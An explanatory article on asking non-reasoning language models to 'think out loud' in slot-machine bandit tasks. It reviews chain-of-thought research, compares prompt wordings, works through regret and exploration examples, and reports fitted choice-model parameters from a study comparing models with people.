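# Asking non-reasoning language models to think out loud in decision tasks

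## Prompts for written reasoning, non-reasoning models and bandit tasks

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers developed it on arithmetic and logic problems, where a known sequence of steps leads to the answer, and the best-known wording, "Let's think step by step", reflects that origin. Many decisions, such as choosing between two slot machines after a handful of payouts, have no such sequence, though a person can still reason about them.

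Some researchers use looser wording for bandit tasks. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a slot-machine game and ended the prompt with either "You can think out loud and answer the number" (a think-out-loud prompt) or "Do not explain, answer the number" (a direct-answer prompt). The reasoning text that a model writes in response to a think-out-loud prompt is an elicited trace.

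### How text before an answer can affect it

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and its own output so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

This makes the order of reasoning and answer important. In one trace from the slot-machine game, a DeepSeek model works out that machine 1 has averaged 8.5 and machine 2 has paid 10, and then picks machine 2. By the time the model reaches the final "2", both averages are part of its input and can raise the probability of that digit. Had the model written "2" first and the averages afterwards, the averages could not have influenced the digit at all. (A request for an explanation is a different matter. It stands in the prompt, ahead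 of everything, so it may alter the choice even when the explanation itself comes too late to do so.)

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but the answer need not depend on it. The prompt alone may already have made the model nearly certain to choose one machine, in which case the reasoning has little effect on the choice.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested whether reasoning must come before the answer to help, using math word problems and two large Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. When the reasoning came after the answer, the models solved about as many problems as they did with no reasoning. The researchers also tested whether extra tokens help merely by giving the model more room to compute. They had the models print a row of dots before answering, one for each character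 of the equation needed, and the models again did about as well as with no reasoning. So for these problems, the benefit came from the content of the text before the answer. This is less clear for a slot-machine choice, since picking the better average from a short list of payouts may take no written working.

### From worked examples to a single sentence

The idea of giving a model space for intermediate work is slightly older than the name. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier version called "scratchpads", intended mainly for computer programs.

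Wei and colleagues prompted models with example questions in which a short piece of reasoning came before each answer. Prompts at the time usually gave only the questions and answers before posing a new question. In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer explains that he started with 5, that the two cans hold 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples in the prompt, PaLM's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than they did without it. On problems that take a single step, the gains were very small or negative.

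A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and kept only a trigger sentence. Their procedure has two stages:

1. The model receives the question followed by "Let's think step by step" and continues the text.
2. The researchers feed the question, the trigger and the model's reasoning back in, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and let the model finish the sentence.

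In the second stage the reasoning is quite literally part of the prompt. An OpenAI model of the time, text-davinci-002, went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. (They also compared different trigger phrases.)

Kojima and colleagues' less famous results are more relevant to decision tasks. The trigger sentence made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, which they expected because those problems need no multi-step reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. The large gains came mostly on problems that break into steps, so they can't be assumed for a slot-machine game. Zhang and colleagues invited models to think out loud rather than step by step because their game does not involve well-defined, step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

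### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

The models in those 2022 experiments wrote reasoning because the prompt led them to. Developers have since trained some models, called reasoning models, to write extended reasoning before answering, usually through reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed). OpenAI calls the units of this text "reasoning tokens", and Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes an internal "thinking process" that precedes the response. A non-reasoning model either lacks this training or is a hybrid model whose reasoning mode the user has switched off.

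A hybrid model with its reasoning mode off still differs somewhat from a model from 2022, because it has been shaped by the training that taught it to reason. Google Cloud also warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still put reasoning-style text in its ordinary output when its thinking budget is zero, so an experimenter who wants a clean direct-answer condition has to check for such text.

As of late 2026, the strongest commercial models no longer let users turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable thinking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 lets users turn off only the thinking that comes before the response, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets them turn thinking off except at its highest effort settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject a reasoning effort of "none", though GPT-6.1 Terra still accepts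 it. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high levels for Gemini 4 Argon, with none below low.

Some cheaper and more open models can still run without reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a default mode that users can turn off for any request. Qwen3, a generation of Alibaba's open Qwen models, offers thinking and non-thinking modes within a single model, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. For the two-billion-parameter version of the newer Qwen3.5, DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B* page lists results in an "Instruct (Non-Thinking) Mode". "Instruct" refers to instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction-tuned models without reasoning training are the third place to find non-reasoning behaviour, and they include the three "basic" models in the slot-machine study, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

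One practical reason to keep studying non-reasoning models is that their traces are visible. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its thinking models, only a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI's reasoning tokens do not appear in the response. An elicited trace is ordinary output, so the reader can see all of it. However, the same experiment may not transfer to the newest systems. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, might refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. An experimenter would have to test whether wording as mild as "You can think out loud" triggers a refusal.

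### The bandit task

The slot-machine game is a bandit task, named after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In each round, the player chooses one of several options, called arms. The chosen arm gives a reward that varies from round to round around an average the player does not know. The player does not see what the other arms would have given. The goal is to maximize the total reward.

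Zhang and colleagues used two versions of the bandit task, both borrowed from experiments on people. One has two machines with fixed average payouts and lasts 10 rounds, and the other has four machines whose average payouts drift over 300 rounds. Before each choice, the model sees a list of its earlier choices and their payouts, but not the reasoning it wrote in earlier rounds.

In a made-up game, machine 1 pays 6 on average and machine 2 pays 9. The player does not know these averages, and six rounds go as follows.

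| Round | Machine chosen | Payout | Average seen so far, machine 1 | Average seen so far, machine 2 | Regret added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | none | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 6.3 | 9 | 0 |

In rounds 3 and 4 the player exploits by taking the machine with the better record. In round 5 they explore by trying machine 2 even though it looks worse, and learn that its first payout of 5 was bad luck. Exploring lowers the expected payout if the neglected machine really is worse, and exploiting lowers it if the favourite is worse. The player has to weigh these risks without knowing which applies.

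Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, the player picks an option because they know little about it, as when a player returns to machine 2 in round 5 because a single payout is little evidence. In random exploration, the choice varies regardless of how uncertain each option is. A player who strays from the favourite one time in ten, whatever they know, might also have picked machine 2 in round 5. Researchers cannot tell from a single choice which kind of exploration produced it, but over many choices only directed exploration favours the less-tried machine. They therefore estimate the mix by fitting equations to the whole record of choices. Zhang and colleagues report from earlier work that people use both.

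Directed exploration can also appear in a model's written reasoning. In one trace from the study, a Gemini model lists rewards of −8 and −6 from machine 1 and −8, 0 and −9 from machine 2. It calculates that machine 2 has the slightly better average, mentions the small sample, and picks machine 1 because it has played that machine less.

Regret measures what the player's choices cost. For each round, take the average payout of the best machine and subtract the average payout of the machine chosen, then add up the differences:

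regret after T rounds = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), for t = 1 to T

Here μ* is the best machine's true average and μ(aₜ) is the true average of the machine chosen in round t. In the example, rounds 1, 3 and 4 each add 9 − 6 = 3 and the other rounds add nothing, so regret is 9. Because the calculation uses true averages, it leaves out luck in the payouts. The player actually collected 46 points, against an expected 54 from playing machine 2 throughout, but that gap of 8 reflects both bad choices and luck. (For the four-machine game, Zhang and colleagues use the actual payouts instead of the averages.) Low regret also doesn't prove good exploration. A player who happened to start on machine 2 and never left it would have zero regret and would have learned nothing about machine 1.

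Three standard algorithms serve as yardsticks for people and models alike, and round 5 of the example shows how they differ.

- **Epsilon-greedy** takes the machine with the best observed average most of the time and a machine at random with a small probability, epsilon. With epsilon at 0.1, the value in the study, it would pick machine 1 with probability 0.95. This is random exploration in its plainest form.
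- **UCB**, short for "upper confidence bound", adds to each machine's average a bonus that shrinks as the machine gets more tries, and takes the highest total. The study's bonus is s × √(2 log f(t) / N), where s is the spread of the machine's payouts, N is the number of tries and f(t) = 1 + t log² t grows with the round number t. Before round 5 the totals come to about 9 for machine 1 and about 12 for machine 2 (for a machine with a single payout, the study sets s to √10). UCB therefore picks machine 2, which is directed exploration.
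- **Thompson sampling** draws one plausible value for each machine's average, given the payouts so far, and takes the machine with the highest draw. Draws for a little-known machine scatter widely, so it sometimes wins. Zhang and colleagues describe this as random exploration, although the randomness here does depend on uncertainty and so fits the definition above only loosely.

Asking a language model to think out loud in round 5 raises two questions. The first is whether the request changes which machine the model picks, and how. Researchers can answer this by comparing many games with and without the request, without reading any traces. The second is what a reader can learn about the choice from the traces. If the model writes that it will return to machine 2 because it has tried it only once, that may be why it picks machine 2, or it may have been going to pick machine 2 anyway for some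 other reason. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but acknowledged that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

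## Comparisons of prompt wording: "think out loud", "step by step" and direct answers

The think-out-loud and direct-answer prompts in Zhang and colleagues' slot-machine game are identical up to the last sentence. Both tell the model that it is "a real human agent" playing for points and ask which machine it chooses.

### What each wording asks for

The think-out-loud prompt ("You can think out loud") makes thinking out loud optional. A model can follow it by replying with only "2", or by writing a calculation, a hunch or a remark about its luck. The direct-answer prompt ("Do not explain") forbids explaining instead of just omitting the invitation to think out loud. Explaining usually means justifying a choice to somebody else, so the two prompts differ in tone as well as in whether they let the model reason.

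Kojima and colleagues originally placed "Let's think step by step" after "A:", so the phrase opened the model's own answer rather than permitting or commanding it to reason. Later researchers have also put such phrases in the user's message as a request.

Two recent studies of decisions use commands to elicit reasoning. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In its reasoning condition, the model must give steps and end with a fixed sentence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which limits the reasoning to 100 words and ends with "Let's think step by step: 1.", so the model continues from the first item of a numbered list.

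| Wording | Used in | Form | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can think out loud and answer the number" | Zhang and colleagues | Permission | Anything, plus a number |
| "Let's think step by step" | Kojima and colleagues | Opening of the model's own answer | Ordered steps |
| "Think through your decision step by step" | *Do Language Models Mix?* | Command | Ordered steps, then a set closing sentence |
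| "First break down the problem into smaller steps" | *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* | Command | Numbered steps, then the choice |
| "Do not explain, answer the number" | Zhang and colleagues | Ban | A number |

Ordered steps suit a derivation, where each line follows from the one before, while free commentary suits weighing options, where considerations can conflict and neither follows from the other. It is less obvious than it seems which approach suits a bandit task.

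### How much mathematics a bandit task contains

Zhang and colleagues' sample traces only partly support their reason for the loose wording, which is that the game involves no step-by-step mathematics. All three traces compare averages, and two calculate them explicitly. The third, from ChatGPT, notes payouts of 21 and 24 from machine 1 and 6 from machine 2, and judges which average is higher without calculating either. The DeepSeek trace reads like a reply to a step-by-step prompt because it lists the payouts, divides, compares, and concludes with a "Therefore".

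The payouts alone do not determine one correct choice in the game, because the value of exploring also depends on how uncertain the averages are and how many rounds remain.

In the Gemini trace, the model chooses machine 1, which has given payouts of −8 and −6, over machine 2, which has been tried more often and has given −8, 0 and −9. In this game, each machine's true average is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and single payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 3.2. For a player who knows this, Bayesian updating puts machine 2 ahead by about 1.2 points a round, with roughly a one-in-three chance that machine 1 is really better. Trying machine 1 again therefore gives up about 1.2 points on average. Compared with another try of machine 2, the extra payout from machine 1 improves later choices by a little under 0.1 points a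 round, assuming the player then sticks with whichever machine looks better. That gain makes up for the loss only if about 16 more rounds follow, and the ten-round game has only four left after this choice.

By this rough calculation, Gemini's choice is a mistake in a 10-round game but a good one in a 300-round game with the same payouts. Someone who knew all the quantities could work through the steps and get an answer. But the prompt gives only the number of rounds, so the model would have to guess the other quantities, including the spread of the payouts.

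The researchers' reason therefore holds in a narrower form than they gave. There is some arithmetic, followed by a judgement that the arithmetic cannot settle. This doesn't make "think out loud" the better wording. None of the three traces includes the number of rounds left. A request for ordered steps might have led a model to count them, or it might only have produced a tidier calculation of the averages.

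### Trigger phrases on problems with a right answer

The best-known comparison of phrases comes from arithmetic. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 of them on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. These are some of the results:

| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "First," | 77.3 |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5 |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | 70.3 |
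| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| No phrase | 17.7 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |

The closest of these to a think-out-loud prompt is "Let's think", which kept about two thirds of the gain from the full sentence. It probably did worse because it can continue in many ways, while some other openings lead naturally into an orderly calculation. This seems more likely than the loss of the specific words "step by step", since "First," did nearly as well as the full sentence without mentioning thinking, and "logically" was a good substitute for "step by step". The researchers noticed that different phrases produced quite different styles of reasoning.

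Two years later, the choice of phrase mattered much less. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared four common chain-of-thought prompts on seven datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, and found only small differences, with no prompt consistently best. This may be because developers had by then trained such models to write out their reasoning on reasoning problems, so that any reasonable phrase is enough to start it. However, the comparison covers only one fairly small model and measures only accuracy. Two phrases that give equal accuracy on exam questions could still lead a model to explore differently in a game where no single choice is marked right or wrong.

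The wording of the direct-answer prompt can matter just as much. Kojima and colleagues report that the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on several background facts. Almost all of this gain came from a badly worded direct-answer prompt, which scored far below what guessing would give. When the researchers ended both prompts with a plain "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% for the direct-answer prompt and 52.3% for the step-by-step prompt.

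One of their examples from CommonsenseQA, the everyday-knowledge test, shows how step-by-step reasoning can fail when the task is to compare options. The question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the choices include a child's room and a house. With the step-by-step prompt, the model reasons that the car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it answers "house". Each step is reasonable, but the expected answer is the child's room, which the model picked when it answered without reasoning. In another example, the model can't narrow the options down and answers "B, C, and D", which wouldn't work in a bandit task, where the player has to name one machine.

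### Where written reasoning helps outside mathematics

Sprague and colleagues asked more generally which tasks benefit from written reasoning. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a direct-answer prompt, giving 1,218 comparisons. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

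Their own experiments covered 20 datasets and 14 models, including GPT-4o-mini, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Average accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% in mathematics, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions and from 58.3% to 60.3% on "soft reasoning", which goes beyond simple inference but has no formal solution method. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose by about four points. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in the knowledge group, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

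An average gain of two points on non-mathematical tasks can include large gains and losses for individual models. In one of the soft-reasoning sets, the model reads a story and allocates people to jobs, which is close to a decision task. With the chain-of-thought prompt, 10 of the 14 models did worse on this set. Phi-3 Small fell from 61.6% to 47.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4%.

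Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out to find out why reasoning helps. On most tasks, having a plan accounted for little of the gain. The models benefited mainly from writing out the calculations, and a conventional program did even better at those. If this explanation is right, reasoning should help little in a short bandit game, which requires hardly any calculation. Written reasoning could still change how often the model explores, which none of these benchmarks measures.

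*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 Wharton report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting. According to this summary, the report found that the prompts help non-reasoning models, especially older or smaller ones, and do almost nothing for reasoning models. The summary adds that the report tested only one chain-of-thought wording, with 25 trials per question, so the results bear on whether to ask for reasoning but not on how to phrase the request. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues also question the finding itself, because of how researchers usually obtain direct answers.

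### Direct-answer prompts that fail to stop the reasoning

Direct-answer conditions are meant to exclude reasoning but can still contain it. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any reasoning mode switched off, to give the final answer without any working. They counted replies of more than 16 tokens as long. On GSM8K, a school-mathematics benchmark, 43% of replies were long, with rates ranging from 0% to 100% across models. On the same benchmark, 63% of the long replies contained reasoning, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

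For comparison, the researchers also forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, step-by-step prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, by 2.7 points over asking for a direct answer and by 16.0 points over forcing one. The first gain was smaller because the model still reasoned in most of its answers when it was only asked to answer directly.

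How the researchers phrased the request affected how often models reasoned. With no instruction about working, every model replied at length on GSM8K. With "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances.", a third of replies were still long. Forced answers barely responded to the wording: their accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six requests tried. (They aren't a perfect control either, since starting a model's reply for it changes how some models answer.)

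A direct answer is probably easier to get for a choice between two numbered machines than for a mathematics problem. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that models were most likely to keep reasoning against instructions when the question was open-ended, less likely when it was multiple-choice, and least likely when it was yes-or-no. Adding candidate answers to the same question made bare replies much easier to get. But the problem does occur in bandit tasks. *TextBandit* (2025), which tested models on a bandit described in plain text and tried to remove written reasoning, reports that Qwen3-8B took exceptionally long because it "kept trying to reason".

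In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, nothing enforces the instruction "Do not explain". If some direct-answer replies contained reasoning anyway, the comparison understates the effect of thinking out loud. "You can think out loud" only permits reasoning, so some replies in that condition may be bare numbers, which would also shrink the measured difference. Counting the tokens in each reply is an easy way to check for both problems, though a long reply doesn't always contain reasoning.

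Asking a model to think step by step does not always make it reason before it answers. In a small follow-up test for *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), which used only GPT-4, the researchers compared the model's scores with people's judgements. When they added "Let's think step-by-step." to the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes reasoned first, sometimes gave its reasons after the score, and sometimes gave none. They then told it "You have to provide reasons before arriving at a final integer score". The reasons now came first, but the scores still matched people's judgements less well than with no reasoning prompt.

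### An experiment that would separate the wordings

Zhang and colleagues found that thinking out loud increased directed exploration in the two-machine game compared with producing no trace, but they had no step-by-step condition, so they can't say whether the loose wording contributed to the effect. The matching-pennies and self-directed learning studies compared a step-by-step command with a short reply and did not include a looser invitation to reason. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) varied the wording of a bandit prompt and found that stating the maximum number of trials or encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" did not improve performance. But those changes were to the description of the task, so they don't show how to word an invitation to reason.

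A proper test needs at least five conditions, with the rest of the prompt held fixed.

| Condition | What the model does | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Think out loud | Comments freely, then gives a number | Free commentary, compared with ordered steps |
| Step by step | Writes ordered steps, then gives a number | Ordered steps, compared with free commentary |
| Explain afterwards | Gives a number, then its reasons | The effect of expecting to explain, compared with a direct answer |
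| Filler | Writes dots to the length of a typical trace, then gives a number | The effect of extra tokens without content |
| Direct answer | Gives a number at once | The baseline |

The third condition, "explain afterwards", measures any effect of the request itself, such as more cautious choices. If it shifts choices as much as "think out loud" does, the content of the trace is probably not causing the shift.

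The instructions should also be equally forceful. Replacing "You can think out loud" with "Think step by step" changes a permission to a command as well as free commentary to ordered steps. Researchers could phrase both as commands, or add the two missing combinations ("Think out loud" and "You can think step by step"). They would also need several paraphrases of each instruction, because a difference between two single sentences could come from their particular wording. When Ariel and colleagues reworded only the sentence asking for a direct answer, it reversed which of two models gained more from reasoning in 13% of model pairs on GSM8K.

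Length is harder to control. If step-by-step traces run to 150 words and think-out-loud traces to 60, any difference in choices could come from the length rather than the wording. A word limit on both would help. Comparing choices among replies of similar length would also help, but a model may write more when the choice is difficult, which would bias that comparison.

In a normal game, a model that tries machine 2 in round 3 gets different information from one that doesn't, so by round 6 the wordings are being compared on different problems. Researchers could instead record a set of histories and ask for the next choice from each one under every wording. This loses some realism, because the model has to continue from choices it may not have made, so it would be worth running complete games as well. Each reply costs little, but detecting a rise in exploratory choices from 30% to 35% takes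 about 1,400 independent replies per condition, at a 5% significance level and 80% power.

The researchers could also use recorded histories to vary the number of rounds left, presenting Gemini's five payouts once with 4 rounds to follow and once with 40. A player who weighs the value of information should try machine 1 more often in the longer game. If one wording widens this gap between the two games, the model is taking the remaining rounds into account, whether or not they appear in its trace. An equal increase in both games would show only that the wording makes the model explore more in general.

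## Choice models fitted to bandit play with and without thinking out loud

A single choice can't show whether a player is exploring in a directed or a random way, so Zhang and colleagues fitted choice models to whole games in their slot-machine study, since published in the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science*. A choice model is an equation that predicts each choice from the earlier payouts. It has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, that describe the player, and fitting it means finding the values that best account for the player's choices. The researchers fitted the same equations to people, to standard algorithms, and to language models with and without the invitation to think out loud.

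### The players

The human data for the two-machine game come from a 2018 study by Gershman, in which 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new pair of machines in each game. Each language model played 300 such games under each prompt. The human data for the drifting four-machine game come from *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, a 2020 study of 31 men by Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues. Each language model played this game 15 times under each prompt.

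The researchers ran the three non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, in March and April 2025. As a check, they also ran three models with trained reasoning: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

People and models played under different conditions. Chakroun and colleagues' participants lay in a brain scanner, had 1.5 seconds to make each choice, and had to remember what the machines had paid. (The experiment was about dopamine, and Zhang and colleagues used only the placebo sessions.) The language models had no deadline and saw a complete written list of past choices and payouts. The human results for the four-machine game therefore come from people choosing quickly and from memory, so a model that matches them isn't necessarily playing well.

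### From payouts to estimates

To predict a choice, the equations need some measure of what the player believes about each machine. Beliefs can't be observed, so the researchers calculate what a sensible learner would believe after the same payouts. They use a Kalman filter, a standard rule for updating an estimate from noisy measurements. For each machine the filter keeps an estimated average, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. When a machine pays r points in the two-machine game, the update is:

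k = s² / (s² + 10)

new m = m + k(r − m)

new s² = (1 − k)s²

The 10 is the variance of single payouts around a machine's true average. The gain k is the share of the surprise (r − m) that is added to the old estimate. It is close to 1 when the player knows almost nothing about the machine, and it shrinks as evidence builds up. Every machine starts with m = 0 and s = 10, which matches how the experimenters generated the true averages.

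Take the payouts from the DeepSeek trace, in which machine 1 paid 5 and 12 and machine 2 paid 10.

| Payout | Gain | Estimate afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 pays 5 | 0.91 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Machine 1 pays 12 | 0.48 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Machine 2 pays 10 | 0.91 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

Machine 2 is about one point ahead, and its estimate is less certain. The estimate is 9.1 rather than 10 because a single payout doesn't fully override the starting guess of 0.

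The model for the four-machine game needs an extra step between rounds because the true averages keep changing. This step moves each estimate slightly towards 50, the level the averages tend to return to, and increases the uncertainty about every machine. The uncertainty about a machine therefore keeps growing while the player leaves it alone, however often they tried it earlier.

Chakroun and colleagues give 4 and 2.8 as the standard deviations of the payout noise and the drift, but Zhang and colleagues' *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”* lists them as variances. This may be only a misprint, which would not affect the results. But if the fitting code used them as variances, the filter's uncertainty about machines that had not been played for a long time was up to 40% too low. That would change the size of some fitted values in the four-machine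 game, but probably not their direction.

### From estimates to choices

The main equation, SM-3, comes from Chakroun and colleagues. It gives each machine a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

score of machine i = mᵢ + φsᵢ + ρIᵢ

P(choose i) = exp(β × score of i) / Σ exp(β × score of j), summed over all machines j

Here Iᵢ is 1 for the machine the player chose in the previous round and 0 for the others. The exponential formula, called a softmax, makes the machine with the highest score the most likely choice but not a certain one.

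Each of the three parameters describes one habit.

- **β (beta)** sets how strongly choices follow the scores. With β = 0.27, a machine that is 5 points ahead gets chosen about 79% of the time, and with β = 0.44 about 90% of the time. A lower β means more random exploration.
- **φ (phi)** is the uncertainty bonus. A φ of 2 means that one extra point of standard deviation attracts the player as much as two extra points of expected payout. A positive φ indicates directed exploration, and a negative φ means that the player favours machines they know well.
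- **ρ (rho)** is perseveration. A ρ of 2 means that the machine chosen last time gets a two-point head start, whatever it paid.

In the example, machine 2 leads by 1.00 point on its estimate and by 0.83 on its standard deviation. Without thinking out loud, DeepSeek-V3's fitted values are β = 0.265 and φ = −0.220. Leaving out ρ for now, machine 2's lead in score is 1.00 − 0.220 × 0.83, or about 0.82. Multiplying by β gives 0.22, which corresponds to a 0.55 probability of choosing machine 2. With thinking out loud, the fitted values are β = 0.319 and φ = 2.552, so the lead grows to 1.00 + 2.552 × 0.83, or about 3.12, and the probability rises to 0.73. Nearly all of the rise comes from φ, since changing β alone would have raised the probability only to 0.56.

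In this case the less familiar machine also looks better, so a player who chose it would be exploring and exploiting at once. Suppose instead that machine 2 had paid 8, which puts its estimate about 0.8 points below machine 1's. With DeepSeek's fitted values, the probability of choosing machine 2 is then 0.43 without a trace and 0.60 with one, so thinking out loud shifts DeepSeek from favouring the better-looking machine to favouring the less familiar one. With the values fitted to people, the probability is 0.51.

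Perseveration makes a large difference to these figures. In the original example, if DeepSeek had played machine 2 last, the full equation gives machine 2 a probability of 0.59 without a trace and 0.84 with one. If it had played machine 1 last, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.59. The gap is wider with a trace because thinking out loud also raised DeepSeek's ρ, from 0.5 to 2.0. By this equation, asking DeepSeek to think out loud increased both its preference for unfamiliar machines and its tendency to repeat its last choice.

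### Fits for the two-machine game

The same pattern appears in Gemini, but hardly at all in GPT-4o-mini.

| Player | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct answer | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 0.30 | 1.67 | 1.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
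| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.32 | 2.55 | 2.02 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.22 | −1.84 | 0.80 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.15 | −5.63 | 0.93 |

For Gemini and DeepSeek, the rise in φ is more than ten times the statistical uncertainty of the estimates. GPT's φ also rose by more than chance would easily explain, but only to 0.11, with an uncertainty of 0.07. There is therefore little sign that GPT explores in a directed way under either prompt. β rose slightly in all three models, so the invitation to think out loud did not make their choices more erratic, though they remained more random than people's.

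A parameter can have a fitted value without helping to predict anything, so Zhang and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to test whether the uncertainty bonus improves prediction. They estimated how well an equation fitted to all but one player predicts the choices of the player left out. Their scores convert into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the equation gave to the choice the player actually made. For DeepSeek with thinking out loud, adding the uncertainty bonus to an equation with only β raised this probability from 0.66 to 0.72. Without thinking out loud, it stayed at about 0.73. Gemini's rose from 0.67 to 0.71 with thinking out loud and barely changed without it. GPT's hardly changed under either prompt. For people, it rose from 0.68 to 0.71. So uncertainty helps to predict Gemini's and DeepSeek's choices only when they write out their thinking, and this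 conclusion doesn't depend on interpreting the exact size of φ.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a different equation, the probit model from Gershman's study. It has no term for perseveration. It combines three quantities: the difference in estimated payout, the difference in uncertainty, and the difference in payout divided by the total uncertainty about both machines. The last of these captures a more subtle kind of random exploration, in which a given lead counts for less when the player knows little about either machine. (Thompson sampling behaves this way.)

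The results from this equation are similar. When the models thought out loud, the weight on the difference in uncertainty rose from −0.04 to 0.15 for Gemini and from −0.01 to 0.21 for DeepSeek, against 0.14 for people. The weight on the divided payout difference rose from 0.05 to 0.72 for Gemini and from −0.71 to 0.64 for DeepSeek, against 0.88 for people. The weight on the plain payout difference fell almost to zero for both models, and it is also near zero for people. GPT's weights changed little.

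The opposite movements of the last two weights call for some caution. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.79 between estimates of value-guided and random exploration in a two-armed bandit. This suggests that the two measures overlap, so a fit can raise one while lowering the other. The weight on the difference in uncertainty is safer to rely on here, and it agrees with φ.

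The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which differs between the two equations. For the payouts 5, 12 and 10, a trace raises DeepSeek's probability of choosing machine 2 from 0.56 to 0.63 in the probit model and from 0.55 to 0.73 in the softmax without ρ.

### How human-like the play became

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enabling thinking makes the models behave more like people, with a mix of random and directed exploration. This is a fair description of Gemini in the two-machine game, but DeepSeek's φ rose from well below the human average to more than twice that average, and GPT's remained well below it.

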